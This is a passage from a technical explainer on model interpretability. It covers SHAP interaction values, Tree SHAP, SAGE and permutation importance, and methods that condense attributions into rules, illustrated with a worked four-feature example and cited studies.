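A dependence plot can suggest that two features interact, but it does not separate the interaction from the rest of a feature's effect. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) notes that SHAP merges the two, while partial dependence plots ignore interactions. SHAP interaction values separate interactions from the rest of each feature's effect by giving each prediction a table of attributions with one row and one column per feature.

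The calculation for features i and j starts with the effect of revealing i when j is known, and subtracts the effect of revealing i when j is hidden:

∇ᵢⱼ(S) = [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j}) ] − [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

As before, v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The interaction value is a weighted average of this difference over every set S that contains neither i nor j, divided by two:

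Φᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 2)! / (2(d − 1)!) ] × ∇ᵢⱼ(S)

The division by two splits the interaction equally between Φᵢⱼ and Φⱼᵢ. Whatever remains of a feature's SHAP value after subtracting its interactions is its main effect, which goes on the diagonal of the table:

Φᵢᵢ = φᵢ − Σⱼ Φᵢⱼ, summing over all j other than i

Take a case from the example with C = D = 1. Revealing C raises the expected output by 1 only if D is already known, so ∇ is 1 for every set S. The weights in the formula add up to ½, which makes the interaction value 0.5. C's SHAP value is also 0.5, so its main effect is 0. If A = 1 and B = 0 in the same case, the full table is:

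| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each row adds up to the feature's SHAP value, and the whole table adds up to 1.5, the output minus the mean. When C and D differ, their interaction value is −0.5 and both main effects are still 0. The SHAP values of C and D could equally have come from two features with small effects of their own, but the zero main effects in the table rule this out.

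*Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a model of California house prices. For one district, latitude had a positive SHAP value, but most of that value came from an interaction with longitude. The prediction therefore depended mainly on the district's exact location, not just on how far north it is.

Lundberg and colleagues found an interaction between age and sex in the mortality model that was hard to see in the summary plot. In that plot, men have a higher risk than women throughout, but the interaction values showed that the gap changes with age and is widest at about 60. The researchers suggest that heart disease in men around that age could be the reason.

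The second model predicts whether someone with chronic kidney disease will progress to end-stage disease within four years. The data cover 3,939 patients and 10,745 visits, with 333 features. A high white blood cell count raised the predicted risk more when the patient also had high blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly. White cell count is a common marker of inflammation, so this interaction fits the idea that inflammation speeds up the loss of kidney function.

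### What the exact tree algorithm made possible

These plots need attributions for thousands of cases, and interaction values require a table for each case. For the mortality data, the tables contain about 90 million numbers. KernelSHAP and similar methods must run the model many times to reduce the random error in their estimates. Lundberg and colleagues calculated that estimating SHAP values precisely for the kidney data would have taken almost two days of processor time, and estimating interaction values would have taken more than three years.

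Their algorithm, Tree SHAP, avoids this by using the structure of decision trees. A path from the top of a tree to one of its final outputs, or leaves, tests only a few features, and the others can't affect whether a case reaches that leaf. The mortality model has 6,765 trees, each at most four splits deep, so no leaf depends on more than four of the 79 features. The algorithm goes through each tree once, tracking what share of all possible feature sets would reach each branch. It records these shares separately for each set size, because the Shapley formula weights sets by size.

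The time needed to explain one prediction grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with every extra feature. In the 2018 tests, explaining one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features took 0.08 seconds. The algorithm computes interaction values by running twice for each feature, once with the feature known and once with it hidden. Its speed also made it practical to cluster patients by their attributions and to monitor a hospital model over time.

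"Exact" refers to the Shapley calculation, not to how the algorithm hides features. When the standard version meets a split on a hidden feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) point out in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* that two trees with identical outputs can therefore get different explanations. An alternative version draws hidden values from background data and gives interventional SHAP values, but it takes longer because it must process every background case.

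Wettenstein and colleagues also made the standard calculation faster, and their code is now part of XGBoost, a widely used program for training boosted trees. For a 1,000-tree model trained on census data, calculating all pairwise interactions for 100 people took 2.4 seconds instead of 32.5.

### Interactions among three or more features

Interactions between pairs of features do not always capture the joint effect of a larger group. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) describes a higher-order interaction as the part of a group's joint effect that its smaller subgroups do not account for. For three features, the calculation takes the expected output when all three are known, subtracts the outputs for each pair, adds those for each single feature and subtracts the output when all three are hidden. It then averages the result over the possible sets of other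 known features, as for pairs.

This step matters because a main effect calculated from pairs alone can be an artefact of an interaction among three or more features. Suppose we replace the C and D term in the example with 8(C − ½)(D − ½)(G − ½), where G is a new independent feature that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The term is still +1 or −1, but now it depends on all three features at once. When it is +1, each feature has a SHAP value of 1/3 and each pair has an interaction value of 1/4. Subtracting C's two interactions from its SHAP value leaves a main effect of −1/6, even though C has no effect of its own.

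Muschalik and colleagues developed the first exact algorithm for interactions of any size in tree models. They used a version of the interaction index whose values add up to the prediction, which those of the basic index generally do not. Wettenstein and colleagues then cut the time to compute all three-way interactions for one prediction of a large forest-cover model from 25.5 seconds to just under one second. For six-way interactions in a related model, their method was about 1,200 times faster.

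Interactions in other kinds of model still have to be estimated. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) presents ProxySHAP, which runs the black box with many different sets of features hidden. It then trains a tree model to predict the black box's output from which features are visible, and calculates that model's interactions exactly. Across 54 datasets, including text and images, ProxySHAP was more accurate than earlier methods, and it can handle more than 1,000 features.

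The tree model is only an approximation, so ProxySHAP can also estimate a correction from the tree model's errors. For interactions among k of n features, the random error in this correction can grow in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹. Thies and colleagues recommend using the correction only with fewer than 30 features or with far more than nᵏ⁻¹ runs of the model. For three-way interactions among 79 features, explaining one prediction would take far more than 6,241 runs.

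### Different interactions with the same value

An interaction value measures strength and direction, but different kinds of logic can produce the same value. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) gives an example with two simple models. One outputs 1 if either of two inputs is on, and the other outputs 1 only if both are on. Suppose each input is on half the time. When both inputs are on, the first model has a total interaction of −0.25, because either input would have been enough. The second model also has a total interaction of −0.25 when only one input is on, because the input that is off blocks the effect of the other.

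Oh's method distinguishes these situations by comparing a feature's effect on its own with its effect alongside the other values in the case. It labels the feature as inactive, standalone, amplified, redundant, gated (switched off by another feature) or reversed. In the four-feature example, A would be standalone and C would be amplified when C = D = 1. On eight real datasets, between 45% and 57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels. The labels depend on a threshold the user must choose for the smallest effect worth counting.

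### Too many plots to compare

The mortality model has 79 dependence plots and 3,081 possible pairs of features, and the kidney model has 55,278 pairs. Nobody can compare that many plots by eye. Tan and colleagues warn that examining many local explanations can take prohibitive human effort on large datasets.

Analysts can rank the pairs by their mean absolute interaction value and plot only the highest. This works well in the four-feature example, where C and D are the only pair with a value above zero. In a real model, however, a strong interaction that affects few people will rank low because the ranking uses averages. To reduce the work, Oh first finds the 12 features that interact most with all the others together, then checks the 66 pairs among them. This method also ranks features, but it does so separately for each prediction, so an interaction that is rare in the population can still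 rank near the top.

### Patterns in the model and causes in patients

All these plots describe how a model's predictions vary. The mortality model adds more risk for high blood pressure at younger ages, but the dependence plot can't show which of several possible reasons explains this. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that high blood pressure may be less surprising in older people, or may take many years to cause fatal complications. It is also possible that people who were especially vulnerable to it died before they could join the study at an older age.

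In the kidney model, predicted risk starts to rise at a systolic pressure of about 125 mmHg. Kidney disease can itself raise blood pressure, so a high reading may partly be a sign of existing damage, and this pattern doesn't show whether lowering blood pressure below that level protects the kidneys. Trials that change patients' blood pressure are a better test, but the results Lundberg and colleagues cite are mixed. Long-term follow-up of one trial suggested that a lower target improved kidney outcomes. SPRINT, which randomly assigned patients to a target below 120 or below 140, found less cardiovascular disease in the lower-target group but no difference in how fast kidney disease progressed.

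## Does a large attribution mean that the feature makes the model more accurate?

No, because attributions are calculated without using the true outcomes. If the model has fitted noise in a feature, that feature can have large attributions and make predictions for new cases less accurate.

*From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (Loecher, 2020) demonstrated the problem with data on Titanic passengers. A random forest predicted who survived from each passenger's age, sex, ticket class and ID number. The ID number has no bearing on survival, but SHAP gave it some importance. Every passenger has a different number, so a deep tree can use it to separate the training cases from one another.

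Simulations gave similar results. Loecher simulated 120 cases with five features unrelated to the outcome and found that SHAP importance was strongly biased toward the features with the most distinct values, which give a tree more places to split. In *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection* (2021), SHAP assigned three irrelevant features even more importance than XGBoost's built-in score did.

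Explaining only cases that a tree had not seen in training did not remove the ID number's spurious importance in the Titanic model. The ID number still affects the trees' predictions in new cases, and an average of absolute values can't show whether it moves them toward the true outcome. The spurious importance disappeared when Loecher used the true outcomes, averaging the signed attributions with a weight of 1 for survivors and 0 for everyone else. Attributions unrelated to survival tend to cancel out among the survivors.

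### Predictive power and SAGE values

SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE), the method introduced by Covert and colleagues, builds the outcomes into the definition of importance. It starts from the predictive power of a set of features S:

power(S) = E[ ℓ(f_∅, Y) ] − E[ ℓ(fₛ(Xₛ), Y) ]

Y is the true outcome, and ℓ is the loss, a measure of error such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. fₛ is the same as v(S) in the SHAP formula, so f_∅ is the model's mean output. The predictive power of S is how much the error falls when the model uses the features in S instead of always predicting its mean output.

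A SAGE value is a feature's Shapley share of this power:

SAGEᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ power(S ∪ {i}) − power(S) ]

The weights are the same as for SHAP values, so SAGE averages the drop in error over all possible orders of revealing the features. The SAGE values of all features add up to the total drop in error from revealing them all. A feature has a negative value if revealing it makes the model's predictions worse on average.

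Covert and colleagues show that, for the best possible classifier with a standard loss called cross-entropy, a feature's SAGE value is also the average amount of information about the outcome that it adds to what the other features already provide.

### SHAP values of the loss

SAGE values are also the column averages of a second attribution matrix, one that explains the model's errors instead of its outputs. For a single case with features x and outcome y, the reduction in error from knowing S is:

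ℓ(f_∅, y) − ℓ(fₛ(xₛ), y)

Dividing this reduction among the features gives the SHAP values of the loss for that case. The average reduction over all cases is power(S), and dividing that average among the features gives the SAGE values. Because Shapley values are linear, we get the same result if we divide each case's reduction first and then average. A feature's SAGE value is therefore the average of its SHAP values of the loss.

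In the four-feature example, the model outputs 3 for the row with A = 1, B = 0, C = 1 and D = 1. If the true outcome is also 3, predicting the mean of 1.5 gives a squared error of 2.25, and knowing all four features reduces the error to 0. The SHAP values of the loss divide this reduction of 2.25 among the features: A gets 1.83, C and D get 0.67 each, and B gets −0.92. B's value is negative because learning that B = 0 lowers the estimate by 0.5, which moves it further from 3 in 18 of the 24 possible orders of learning the features.

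These values can be averaged with their signs because a positive value always means a smaller error. Before SAGE, Lundberg and colleagues used them to monitor a hospital model.

### SAGE in the four-feature example

Suppose the true outcome in the example is f plus random noise that is independent of the features, and the loss is squared error. Always predicting 1.5 gives an average loss equal to the variance of f, which is 6.75, plus the variance of the noise. Using all four features reduces the average loss to the variance of the noise, so the SAGE values must add up to the difference, 6.75.

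Revealing A or B reduces the error by the variance of its term, 1 for A and 4.75 for B, wherever it comes in the order. The interaction term has a variance of 1, and the error falls by that amount only once both C and D are known. Each is revealed after the other in half of the orders, so each gets 0.50.

B now ranks first by a wide margin, whereas A was slightly ahead by mean absolute attribution. Mean absolute attribution measures how much a feature moves the predictions on average, while SAGE measures how much the feature reduces the model's squared error. Without B, the model would be wrong by 9.5 in each of the 40 rows with B = 1, and squaring gives these large errors more weight. Those rows account for 95% of B's SAGE value but only half of its mean absolute attribution.

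The order changes because the loss squares the errors, not because it uses true outcomes. If we used absolute error and there were no noise, hiding A alone would increase the loss by 1.00 and hiding B alone would increase it by 0.95, the same as their mean absolute attributions. People who report SAGE values therefore need to say which loss they used.

Whether a summary uses the actual outcomes matters when the model is wrong. Suppose the model has also learned a spurious effect from a fifth feature, Z, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and unrelated to everything else. The model adds 1.5 to its output when Z = 1 and subtracts 1.5 when Z = 0. Z's mean absolute attribution is 1.50, the highest of the five, but its SAGE value is −2.25 because the spurious effect adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the average squared error on new data.

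This result depends on using new data. In the training data, the spurious effect would have reduced the error, which is why the model learned it. *LLpowershap* (2024), which uses SHAP values of the loss to select features, reports lower values for noise features on test data than on training data.

### Permutation importance and leaving features out

Several older methods also measure importance by changes in error. Permutation importance shuffles one column of the data and records how much the model's error rises. Leave-one-feature-out trains a new model without the feature and compares its error with the original model's. A third method trains a model on one feature alone and compares its error with that of a constant prediction.

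Covert and colleagues group these methods with SAGE as additive importance measures. Each one gives every feature a score φᵢ such that adding up scores approximates the predictive power of a set of features:

power(S) ≈ φ₀ + Σ φᵢ, summing over the features i in S

φ₀ is a constant. Few models are truly additive, so the approximation can't be accurate for every set. Permutation importance and leave-one-feature-out describe what happens when at most one feature is missing, and single-feature models describe what happens when at most one is present. SAGE fits all possible sets at once, by weighted least squares.

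The table compares the scores for the four-feature example with Z added, assuming that models trained on fewer features learn the same effects, including the spurious one.

| Score | A | B | C | D | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute attribution | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| SAGE value | 1.00 | 4.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −2.25 |
| Permutation importance | 2.00 | 9.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
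| Leave-one-feature-out | 1.00 | 4.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −2.25 |
| Single-feature model | 1.00 | 4.75 | 0 | 0 | −2.25 |

C and D are useless alone, so single-feature models give them no credit. Leave-one-feature-out gives each of them full credit for the interaction, because removing either one destroys it. It gives too little credit to two features that are copies of each other. Removing one copy doesn't reduce accuracy, so both appear unimportant, while SAGE splits the credit between them.

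Permutation importance gives Z a score of 0 because Z is equally useless before and after shuffling. This explains why passenger ID didn't get a misleadingly high score in Loecher's Titanic model, but it also means that the score can't show that Z makes the model less accurate. Permutation importance isn't always better than SHAP at recognising noise. In another of Loecher's simulations, with 5 relevant features out of 50, the probability of ranking a relevant feature above an irrelevant one was 0.65 for permutation importance and 0.66 for SHAP.

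For A to D, permutation importance is exactly twice the leave-one-feature-out score. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) proves a general version of this for squared error and the best possible model. It holds even for correlated features, provided that the shuffled values remain plausible given the other features. Ordinary shuffling can violate this condition by pairing a tall person's height with a baby's weight, and the model's output for such a case may be meaningless. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) makes the same criticism of SHAP.

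The best score depends on the decision. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, recommend single-feature scores for judging whether a cheap measurement is useful by itself, leave-one-feature-out scores for deciding whether to collect one more measurement, and Shapley-based scores for dividing credit among several correlated measurements that capture the same thing.

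### The sampling algorithm

Calculating SAGE values exactly would require every possible set of features, so Covert and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

1. Calculate the model's mean output over the dataset.
2. Pick a random case and a random order of the features. Record the loss from predicting the mean output for this case.
3. Reveal the first feature in the order. Fill in the hidden features with values from several background cases, average the model's outputs and calculate the new loss.
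4. Credit the fall in the loss to the feature just revealed. If the loss has risen, the credit is negative.
5. Reveal the remaining features one by one in the same way.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with new cases and new orders, and average each feature's credits.

The variance of the estimates is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of repetitions, so halving the typical error takes four times as many repetitions. The algorithm stops when the largest standard error is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest estimates:

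maxᵢ (σᵢ / √n) < t × (highest estimate − lowest estimate)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of feature i's credits, and t is the chosen fraction.

One could also average the SHAP values of the loss over all cases. In the tests, this needed 100 to 10,000 times as many model runs as SAGE, because it estimates each case precisely before averaging. SAGE uses only one random order of the features for each case it draws, and the errors for single cases average out.

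The standard errors also give confidence intervals, but Burk and colleagues left them out of their software's statistical tests because nobody had established how often the intervals contain the true value. The intervals describe sampling error for one fixed model. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) proves that when SAGE values are used to estimate importance for the best possible model, the main source of error is the gap between the fitted model and that ideal, which more sampling can't reduce.

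### Tests on five datasets

Covert and colleagues tested how well the sum of the SAGE values for a set of features predicts the set's usefulness. They drew 5,000 random sets of features for each dataset (1,500 for MNIST, which contains handwritten digits) and trained a new model on each set. They calculated the correlation between the models' performance and the total importance of the features in each set.

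| Dataset | Features | SAGE | Permutation importance | Leave-one-feature-out | Single-feature models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 16 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Bike demand | 12 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Credit quality | 20 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Breast cancer | 50 | 0.86 | 0.86 | −0.04 | 0.87 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.49 | 0.49 | −0.45 | 0.49 |

Leave-one-feature-out failed on the datasets with more features, where a retrained model can easily compensate for losing any one of them. SAGE ranked first on three datasets and second on the other two, but it never beat permutation importance by more than 0.003, so the much simpler method was almost as good for this purpose. The comparison did not include the mean absolute SHAP value, so it provides no direct evidence that SAGE is better than the usual ranking.

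The methods differed more in a second test on MNIST, in which Covert and colleagues trained new models on only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked pixels. SAGE was the best at finding pixels that gave high accuracy. Single-feature models were the best at finding useless pixels. SAGE also did well at this, but most other methods failed.

In a third test, Covert and colleagues corrupted one feature at a time in the bank marketing data, which record whether customers accepted an offer made by phone. They shifted the month by one in one test set, and converted the length of the call from minutes to seconds in another and to hours in the last. The model was less accurate on all three. Comparing the SAGE values with those from the intact data showed which feature was responsible. The value for the month, for instance, was much lower after the shift.

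The four-feature example shows why the usual ranking can miss such an error. Suppose someone swaps the codes for A, so that 0 means 1 and 1 means 0. A's attributions are still +1 and −1 in equal numbers, so its mean absolute attribution stays at 1.00. But A now moves each prediction in the wrong direction, so its SAGE value falls from 1 to −3. However, calculating the SAGE value requires the true outcomes, which can take years to learn for a loan or a medical prognosis.

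### Drawing hidden features independently

Covert and colleagues define SAGE with observational expectations, but their algorithm fills in the hidden features without regard to the known values, as interventional SHAP does.

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) gives an example in which the two versions differ. A model outputs 2X₁ + X₃ and ignores X₂, which has a correlation of 0.8 with X₁. Each feature has a variance of 1, and the target is the model's own output.

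| Version | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | 2.72 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Interventional | 4.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

The X₁ term has a variance of 4. Under the observational version, X₂ can predict 0.8² = 64% of that variance, or 2.56, if X₂ comes before X₁, and adds nothing if it comes after. X₂ therefore gets half of 2.56, or 1.28, and X₁ gets the remaining 2.72. The interventional version gives all 4 to X₁.

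Drawing hidden features independently thus guarantees a value of zero for any feature the model ignores. However, two perfectly correlated features may no longer get equal values, and the values no longer reflect the information a feature carries about the outcome. Covert and colleagues consider this shortcut undesirable because it can create unrealistic inputs, and they call for methods that avoid it. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prefer the interventional version for scientific work because they think a feature should count as important only if it provides information that the others don't.

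### Newer estimators

Gnasso developed an estimator for the observational version, with tested confidence intervals. It also corrects a bias in the usual squared-error calculation, which averages the model's outputs over a limited number of random draws. This average contains some random error, and squaring turns that into extra loss. Gnasso's method splits the draws into two halves, calculates the prediction error from each half and multiplies the two errors. Their random parts are independent, so they cancel on average.

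In simulations with 500 cases and independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true value between 91% and 96% of the time. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, the rate fell to about 70% for those two, and collecting more data did not help. Gnasso recommends reporting a joint importance for such features.

Another extension is for models that keep learning from a stream of data. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2023), in *iSAGE*, update each SAGE value whenever a new case arrives:

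new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × credit from the new case

A larger α makes the estimate react faster to changes in the model or the data, but also makes it noisier. The method fills in hidden features from a small store of mostly recent cases, and it can calculate either version of SAGE.

The most recent comparison, by Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, used simulated data for which they could calculate the true importance of every feature. They applied observational SAGE to six kinds of model: three versions of boosted trees, two pretrained models for tabular data, and the elastic net, a linear model. Because SAGE takes a lot of computation, they tested it only on datasets with 10 features.

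The choice of model made a large difference when the outcome depended only on interactions. Of the features that SAGE ranked highest, 92% to 96% were truly important with four of the five nonlinear models, compared with 36% with the elastic net, which can't represent interactions. A useful feature can therefore have a low SAGE value because the model failed to learn how to use it.

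## Can the matrix be condensed into rules or a handful of explanations?

An importance score describes one feature, and a plot describes one or two. To see how features combine in a model's decisions, analysts can condense the attribution matrix into a small decision tree or a few rules, or pick a handful of explanations to represent the rest. All of these are short enough to read in full, but they differ in fidelity (how closely they reproduce the model's behavior) and in which cases they cover.

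### The interpretation tree

Yang, Rangarajan and Ranka grow a decision tree from the matrix and call it an interpretation tree. Like any decision tree, it divides the cases by their feature values. Unlike an ordinary one, it uses attributions to choose the splits. The score for splitting on feature j at a threshold t is:

score(j, t) = | mean of φⱼ where xⱼ ≤ t − mean of φⱼ where xⱼ > t |

Here xⱼ is the feature's value and φⱼ is its attribution. The score doesn't use the other features' attributions. A high score means the feature affects the output very differently on the two sides of the threshold.

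The algorithm makes the split with the highest score, then repeats the search among the cases on each side. With so many possible splits, some will score well by chance, so a fully grown tree contains too much detail. Pruning removes the branches that add least to the total score. Attributions from held-out cases determine how large the final tree should be, because differences that arose by chance tend to shrink or vanish in cases the tree has not seen.

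In the four-feature example, B has the highest score at the root. Its mean attribution is 9.5 when B = 1 and −0.5 when B = 0, a difference of 10. A scores 2, and C and D score 0. The tree therefore splits on B first and then on A on both sides, which gives four leaves:

| Leaf | Number of rows | Average output | Actual outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0, A = 0 | 380 | 0 | −1 or 1 |
| B = 0, A = 1 | 380 | 2 | 1 or 3 |
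| B = 1, A = 0 | 20 | 10 | 9 or 11 |
| B = 1, A = 1 | 20 | 12 | 11 or 13 |

Each path down the tree gives a rule, such as "if B = 1 and A = 1, the output is about 12". The leaf averages account for 85% of the variance in the output, but they are off by 1 in every row because the tree does not capture the interaction between C and D.

More data would not help. C's mean attribution is 0 whether C is 0 or 1, both in the whole dataset and within every leaf, so splitting on C never looks worthwhile. After a forced split on C, a split on D would score 1. Among the cases with C = 1, D has an attribution of 0.5 when it equals 1 and −0.5 when it equals 0. The algorithm never reaches that split because it is greedy, meaning it takes the best single step each time without looking ahead. Ordinary decision trees often have the same weakness.

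The score also ignores how many cases fall on each side of a split. A single case with an extreme attribution could determine the first split, so it makes sense to require a minimum number of cases in each node. But if the minimum is 50, the tree can no longer split on B, because B equals 1 in only 40 rows. The only split left is on A, with average outputs of 0.5 and 2.5, and the share of variance accounted for falls from 85% to 15%. This tree does not show that some cases have outputs of 9 or more.

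Yang and colleagues applied the method to models for recognising scenes, classifying newsgroup posts and making predictions about intensive-care patients. The text classifier was 92% accurate, but its tree contained words such as "Posting" and "rutgers" (the name of a university), neither of which relates to a post's topic. Ribeiro and colleagues had earlier found "Posting" in a LIME explanation of a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The word appeared in 22% of that classifier's training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. An analyst who reads explanations one at a time will notice such a word only if they open a post whose explanation includes it, whereas a tree built from the whole matrix can place it at the top.

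These findings show that the tree can pick up real features of a model, but they don't measure how much it leaves out. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the tree's fidelity. A simple check would be to use the leaf averages as predictions and compare them with the model's outputs, as we did for the example.

### Factoring the matrix into patterns

Kim and Seo look for patterns that recur across many explanations, then turn the patterns into rules. They start with LIME explanations that use conditions such as "alcohol ≤ 12.85". A positive coefficient means the condition supports the class in question, while a negative one means the opposite condition, "alcohol > 12.85", supports it.

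Splitting each coefficient into a positive part and a negative part removes the minus signs. For example, a coefficient of −0.3 for "alcohol ≤ 12.85" becomes 0 for that condition and 0.3 for "alcohol > 12.85". Stacking the two parts gives a matrix Φ̄ with twice as many rows.

The next step is non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates Φ̄ by the product of two smaller matrices:

Φ̄ ≈ W × H, with no negative entries in W or H

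Each of the k columns of W is a pattern, a list of conditions with weights that show which of them tend to support the class together. H gives the amount of each pattern in each case's explanation. The algorithm searches for the W and H whose product is closest to Φ̄. Because no entry in W or H is negative, patterns add up without cancelling, so readers can interpret each one separately.

We can factorise the SHAP values from the four-feature example in the same way, and six patterns reproduce the matrix exactly. Four of them each contain only the positive or only the negative part of A or B. The fifth combines the positive parts of C and D, and the sixth combines their negative parts. The factorisation shows that C and D always push the prediction in the same direction, which the interpretation tree could not show.

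Turning that pattern into a rule is harder. C and D both have positive attributions when they both equal 1, but also when they both equal 0, so "positive attribution for C" does not translate into a value of C. Kim and Seo's conversion works because their coefficients belong to conditions, and the sign of a coefficient indicates which side of the threshold favours the class. They build the rules for a class as follows:

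1. Cluster the cases by the amounts of each pattern in their explanations, and keep the clusters in which most cases belong to the class.
2. For each cluster, take the patterns that are strongest on average.
3. Keep the conditions whose weights in those patterns exceed a threshold, and join them with "and".
4. Join the rules from the different clusters with "or".

On a dataset of wines from three origins, the rule for one origin was alcohol above 12.85 and proline (an amino acid) above 755. A wine met the rule for another if it had either colour intensity of at most 3.46 and alcohol of at most 12.85, or proline of at most 682.5.

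### How well the rules match the model

Kim and Seo measure fidelity with the F1 score, which combines two proportions:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of rule-matching cases that the model assigns to the class. Recall is the share of cases the model assigns to that class that match the rule. Both use the model's decisions rather than the true classes, so a rule isn't penalized for copying the model's mistakes. The final score is the average over all classes.

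They tested a random forest, a neural network and AdaBoost (a method that combines many weak classifiers) on each of three datasets, using ten patterns:

| Dataset | Cases | Features | Random forest | Neural network | AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine origin | 178 | 13 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Skin diseases | 366 | 34 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Phone network faults | 793 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

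The rules matched the models well on the wine data and less well elsewhere. On the skin disease data, the models were 96% to 98% accurate, so the low scores came from the rules. Kim and Seo point out that such rules can't represent a weighted sum of features. If a model assigns a case to a class when two measurements total more than 10, the boundary is a diagonal line, but each rule describes a box with sides parallel to the axes. Using more patterns improved the score on these data.

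The network data allowed a different check, because the several experts who labelled the faults had followed a written guideline to keep their labels consistent. The extracted rules were almost the same as the guideline. One fault needed one condition, while another needed four. A company deciding whether to launch a diagnosis system may find this comparison more useful than an F1 score, because its experts can check the rules against the guideline line by line. However, few models come with such a guideline.

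All three datasets are small, and Kim and Seo's method sets its thresholds to maximise the F1 score they report, so the rules may do somewhat worse on new cases. A case can also match more than one rule or none. Kim and Seo accept this because forcing every case into exactly one class would make the rules longer. They value readability over accuracy, though the rule for one skin disease still has six conditions.

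### Rules from sets of important features

A more recent method, *CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025), uses the attributions only to decide which features a rule should mention. It processes each class separately. For every case that the model assigns to the class, it lists each feature that accounts for more than 1% of the total size of that case's attributions. It then finds sets of features that appear together in at least 1% of these lists.

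The number of frequent sets can be enormous, because every subset of a frequent set is also frequent, and a set of ten features has more than a thousand subsets. CFIRE keeps only the closed sets, those that would cover fewer cases if any other feature were added. In a small example with six lists of up to five features, this reduces 19 frequent sets to 7 without losing information.

For each remaining set, CFIRE draws the smallest box that contains the values of the cases sharing those important features. If the box also contains too many cases from other classes, a decision tree divides it into smaller boxes. Finally, a greedy search selects a few boxes that together cover the cases in the class. Each box is a rule, such as "recency between 1 and 4 and amount between 1,250 and 8,500" for predicting who will give blood.

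CFIRE would have less trouble with an interaction like the one between C and D. Their attributions average to zero but are 0.5 or −0.5 in every row, well above the 1% threshold. If we turned the example into a classification problem, both features would therefore be candidates for the rules.

Müller and colleagues tested the method on 14 datasets, with 50 neural networks for each. On the seven datasets with two classes, its average F1 score on new cases was between 0.75 and 0.96. An earlier method, CEGA, also mines attributions for frequent sets but allows at most three features in a set, and its scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.57. Müller and colleagues say this limit makes CEGA's rules too general.

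With more than two classes, CFIRE's scores ranged from 0.41, for networks that were only 42% accurate, to 0.91. On the wine data that both studies used, CFIRE scored 0.66, while Kim and Seo reported 0.92 to 0.94. But the studies used different models and test procedures, and CFIRE extracted its rules from only 36 wines.

They also compared CFIRE with Anchors, which finds a separate rule for each prediction and then selects some of these rules to describe the model. When both methods could use the same number of rules, CFIRE had the higher average F1 score on 13 of the 14 datasets. With no limit on the number of rules, Anchors did better on eight. On a set of loan applications, for example, Anchors scored 0.89 and CFIRE 0.86, but Anchors needed an average of 68 rules to CFIRE's 14, which most readers would find too many for such a small gain.

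### Merging rules instead of attributions

Another option is to skip attributions and start from local rules. Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, object that combining LIME's feature importances produces only a set of numbers, which doesn't express the model's logic and can't replace the model. Their method needs a rule for each explained case, such as "deny the loan if the applicant is unemployed and asks for at most 10,000".

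GLocalX repeatedly merges the two most similar sets of rules. It measures similarity as the number of cases that both sets cover divided by the number that at least one covers. If two rules lead to the same decision, the merge broadens them. For example, a rule that denies loans to office clerks aged 50 or over and another that denies loans to everyone aged 40 or over become a single rule for everyone aged 40 or over. If two rules conflict, the merge keeps the more faithful one unchanged and narrows the other to reduce the overlap.

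Broadening rules can reduce fidelity. When two rules cover separate ranges, such as ages 20 to 30 and 40 to 50, the merged rule covers everything from 20 to 50, including ages that neither rule covered. GLocalX therefore keeps a merge only if it does not worsen a score that rewards both fidelity and short rules, and it stops when no merge passes this test. The final rules can be used to predict new cases. If several rules apply, the most accurate one is used, and cases that match no rule get a default answer. Setzu and colleagues tested GLocalX on four datasets, including Italian tax records, and found that small sets of rules could imitate the models accurately.

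### Picking explanations to read

A reader may prefer a few real examples to a list of rules. Ribeiro and colleagues developed a method called submodular pick for choosing them. The user decides how many explanations they are willing to read, and the method tries to pick a set that shows them as many important features as possible. The value of a set V is:

coverage(V) = Σⱼ Iⱼ, summing over the features j that appear in at least one explanation in V

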